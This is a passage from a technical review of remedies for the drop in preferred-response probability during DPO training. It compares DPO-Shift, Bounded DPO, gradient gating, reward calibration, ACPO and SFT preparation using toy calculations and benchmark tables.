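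A factor of $f = 0.95$ raises the weight ratio to just 1.05, which is enough only for pairs near the edge of the disentanglement band. The example pair with squared gradient norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5 needs a ratio of at least 1.5, or an $f$ of 0.67 or less. In the toy example, $f = 0.95$ gives a loss of 0.30 in outcome A and 0.35 in B, so B is still far better than not training. This may be why, in a later test in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, preferred responses lost almost as much log-probability under DPO-Shift as under DPO.

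**Bounded DPO.** BDPO limits how much the model can gain by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, even if the model never gives the rejected response. With $\lambda = 0.5$, removing that response entirely improves the log ratio by only $\log 2$. Any further improvement has to come from making the preferred response more likely.

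Cho and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the preferred response's probability. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x)$ is at least as large as it was under the reference model. Since the mixture has a floor, the preferred response keeps at least $1 - \lambda$ of its reference probability. In the toy example, its probability can't fall below 0.05. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so individual preferred responses can still fall below this bound.

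BDPO also protects the preferred response from the first step, whereas NCA initially moves in the same direction as DPO. When $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture halves the rejected response's weight at the start of training, giving a ratio of 2 that grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. BDPO beat DPO by small amounts on IFEval and GSM8K at every value of $\lambda$ that Cho and colleagues tried. Its minimiser for a single pair gives the preferred response a probability of one, so long training could still lead to memorisation.

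**Gradient gating.** The gate in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which closes as the rejected response becomes unlikely, multiplies $\hat r^-$ by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ summarises the rejected response's token probabilities. One version uses their geometric mean with $\tau = 0.10$, and the other uses their tenth percentile with $\tau = 0.005$. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

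The paper also measured responses outside the pair, which few tests of remedies do. These are changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, with the first version of the gate:

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

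Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Lower probability for unrelated text isn't harmful in itself, since nobody wants it as an answer. But under DPO, the model's most likely outputs gained 5.9 units while almost everything else fell, which is the pattern expected from squeezing. Gating mostly stopped this shift towards the most likely outputs.

The second version of the gate removes at most 56% of the downward push, yet preferred responses still gained 1.3 units. This result and BDPO's starting ratio of 2 suggest that roughly halving the downward push is often enough to prevent the drop, although the gate also prolongs the upward push on the preferred response.

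Across four models and two datasets, preferred responses gained probability under gating in all eight combinations. But gating can also stop training from making rejected responses much less likely. For each model, the paper reports the gated variant that changed rejected responses least. On Qwen1.5-7B, they lost 0.8 units instead of 10.5. On LLaMA-7B, where DPO had caused almost no displacement, they became slightly more likely, which defeats the purpose of the training if the rejected response is a dangerous answer. In 32 comparisons of answer quality, judge models preferred the gated version 52% to 69% of the time, but these comparisons reused the same 30 prompts.

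**Reward calibration.** Chen, Wu and colleagues multiply the preferred gradient by $\sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divide the rejected gradient by the same factor. This moves the weight ratio $r$ to the centre of the disentanglement band, $r^* = \|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$. For the example pair, $r^*$ is 2 and DPO's ratio is 1, so the factor is 1.41. The preferred response's log-probability then rises by 0.35 instead of falling by 0.5, and the rejected response's falls by 0.71 instead of 2.5. The gap between them grows about half as fast as under DPO.

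Measuring gradient norms only in the output layer limits the extra training time. Training Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and fully fine-tuning Pythia-410M took 59 minutes instead of 50.

Calibration's largest reported gain was on Mistral-7B, where it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the low score without calibration looks more like a fault in the evaluation than damage from displacement. The uncalibrated DPO model's scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC were identical to two decimal places to those of a failed DDRO run that solved no mathematics problems. Yet the DPO model solved 37.6% of GSM8K, as many as the models that trained normally. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8 to 45.3 and changed the averages for other losses by between −0.05 and +1.33. On open-ended answers, a calibrated Pythia-2.8B did beat plain DPO, with a 70.6%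 win rate as judged by DeepSeek V3.2.

The same idea works for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that displacement is especially harmful in these models, because a model that loses confidence in correct descriptions falls back on what usually appears in text. The two responses in a pair also tend to be similar. The researchers produced some of their rejected responses by having the model continue the opening of a preferred response without seeing the image.

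ACPO multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor that it recomputes during training:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat r^+ - \tau}{\hat r^-}, \qquad \tau = 0.1\,\big(|y^+| + |y^-|\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and in practice $\hat\alpha$ is kept between 0.3 and 0.95. The factor stays near the upper limit until the margin reaches the target $\tau$, then shrinks as the margin grows further.

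Within those limits, the formula makes $\hat r^+ - \hat\alpha\, \hat r^-$ equal to $\tau$, so the gradient has a constant scale of $\sigma(-\tau)$. This scale is 0.27 for two five-token answers but about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for two 100-token answers, which effectively stops training on the pair. The adaptive factor should therefore matter mainly for short answers.

On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, DPO lowered the score of InternVL3-14B from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. DPO-Shift with a fixed factor of 0.95 did nearly as well, at 89.0. The gap was larger on the 8-billion-parameter version, where ACPO scored 89.3 and DPO-Shift scored 86.9.

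These results support weakening the rejected term, but they are weaker evidence about displacement. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses peaked early and then fell to about +2, while under ACPO it stayed near +10. A positive reward means that these responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so DPO had not displaced them by the standard definition. The 320,000 training pairs are also proprietary, which makes the study hard to repeat.

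### Preparing the model or changing the optimiser

Ren and Sutherland run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down. This should weaken squeezing. ChatGPT preferred the resulting models to those trained without this step 65%, 69% and 67% of the time after two, four and six epochs.

However, the answers improved without the drop getting smaller. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested this preparation on Pythia-410M, preferred responses lost 12.2 units, slightly more than the 11.9 under DPO alone. Unrelated responses lost 20.3 units instead of 27.6. The preparation seems to limit how concentrated probability becomes without protecting the preferred response. It also teaches the model to imitate answers that people rejected, which is a poor idea when those answers are unsafe.

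Another proposal is to change the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a small trial move in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. Making the trial move in the logits takes little compute and could reduce squeezing. In the example of four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, where training pushes down the last one, the trial move makes that token more likely and the most likely token less likely. Each other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the top token then gains less. With a trial move of length 0.5, one step of size 1 takes the top token to 0.79 instead of 0.80. A trial move of length 2 would limit it to 0.74. Tokens 2 and 3 still lose probability in both cases, so the method reduces squeezing but does not remove it.

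### How the remedies compare

The second column gives the toy loss at the start, in outcome A, and in outcome B, with $\beta = 1$ and each response treated as a single token. Filtering, calibration and preparation do not change the loss function.

| Remedy | Start, A, B | Preferred response in tests | Control over unlabelled responses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES filter | 0.69, 0.29, 0.29 | Still fell | Indirect, through the choice of pairs | Discards at least 85% of pairs |
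| SFT term ($\alpha = 1$) | 3.00, 2.18, 6.10 | Rose | None beyond raising the preferred response | Memorisation, drift from the reference |
| DPOP ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.69, 0.29, 2.49 | Rose or held steady | None | Extra setting |
| PRO | 0.69, 0.58, 1.53 | Rose | Only their total probability | Sensitive extra setting |
| SquaredPO | 0.69, 0.17, 0.00 | Fell less | None | Little learning at the tested settings |
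| DPO-Shift ($f = 0.95$) | 0.69, 0.30, 0.35 | Small to large improvement over DPO | None | Weaker separation |
| BDPO ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.69, 0.41, 2.88 | Rose | None beyond raising the preferred response | Extra setting |
| Gating | 0.69, 0.49, 3.50 | Rose | Unrelated text changed little | Rejected response may barely fall |
| Reward calibration | 0.69, 0.29, 0.29 | Fell less in most runs | None | Slower separation, longer training |
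| ACPO | 0.69, 0.43, 0.60 | Rose | None | Tested only on private data |
| SFT on both responses | 0.69, 0.29, 0.29 | Still fell | Slightly less concentration | Imitates rejected answers |

The CHES filter and SFT on both responses led to better answers even though the probability of preferred responses kept falling. SquaredPO comes closest to reducing the drop without fixing the underlying problem, since the probability fell less but the model also improved little. For most of the other remedies, there is strong evidence of a higher likelihood for preferred responses, but weaker evidence that users get better answers.

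### What developers use

Guo and colleagues list Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mixtral among the model families whose developers adopted DPO. The added likelihood term has also been used in large models, since Cho and colleagues name the report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B as a source for the term. This safeguard is easy to adopt because it needs only the log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

Those recipes date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what developers do in late 2026. Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company SenseTime offer a more recent sign of industrial interest. They describe DPO as the prevailing way to align vision-language models, and they tried ACPO on the company's closed models before testing it on public ones.
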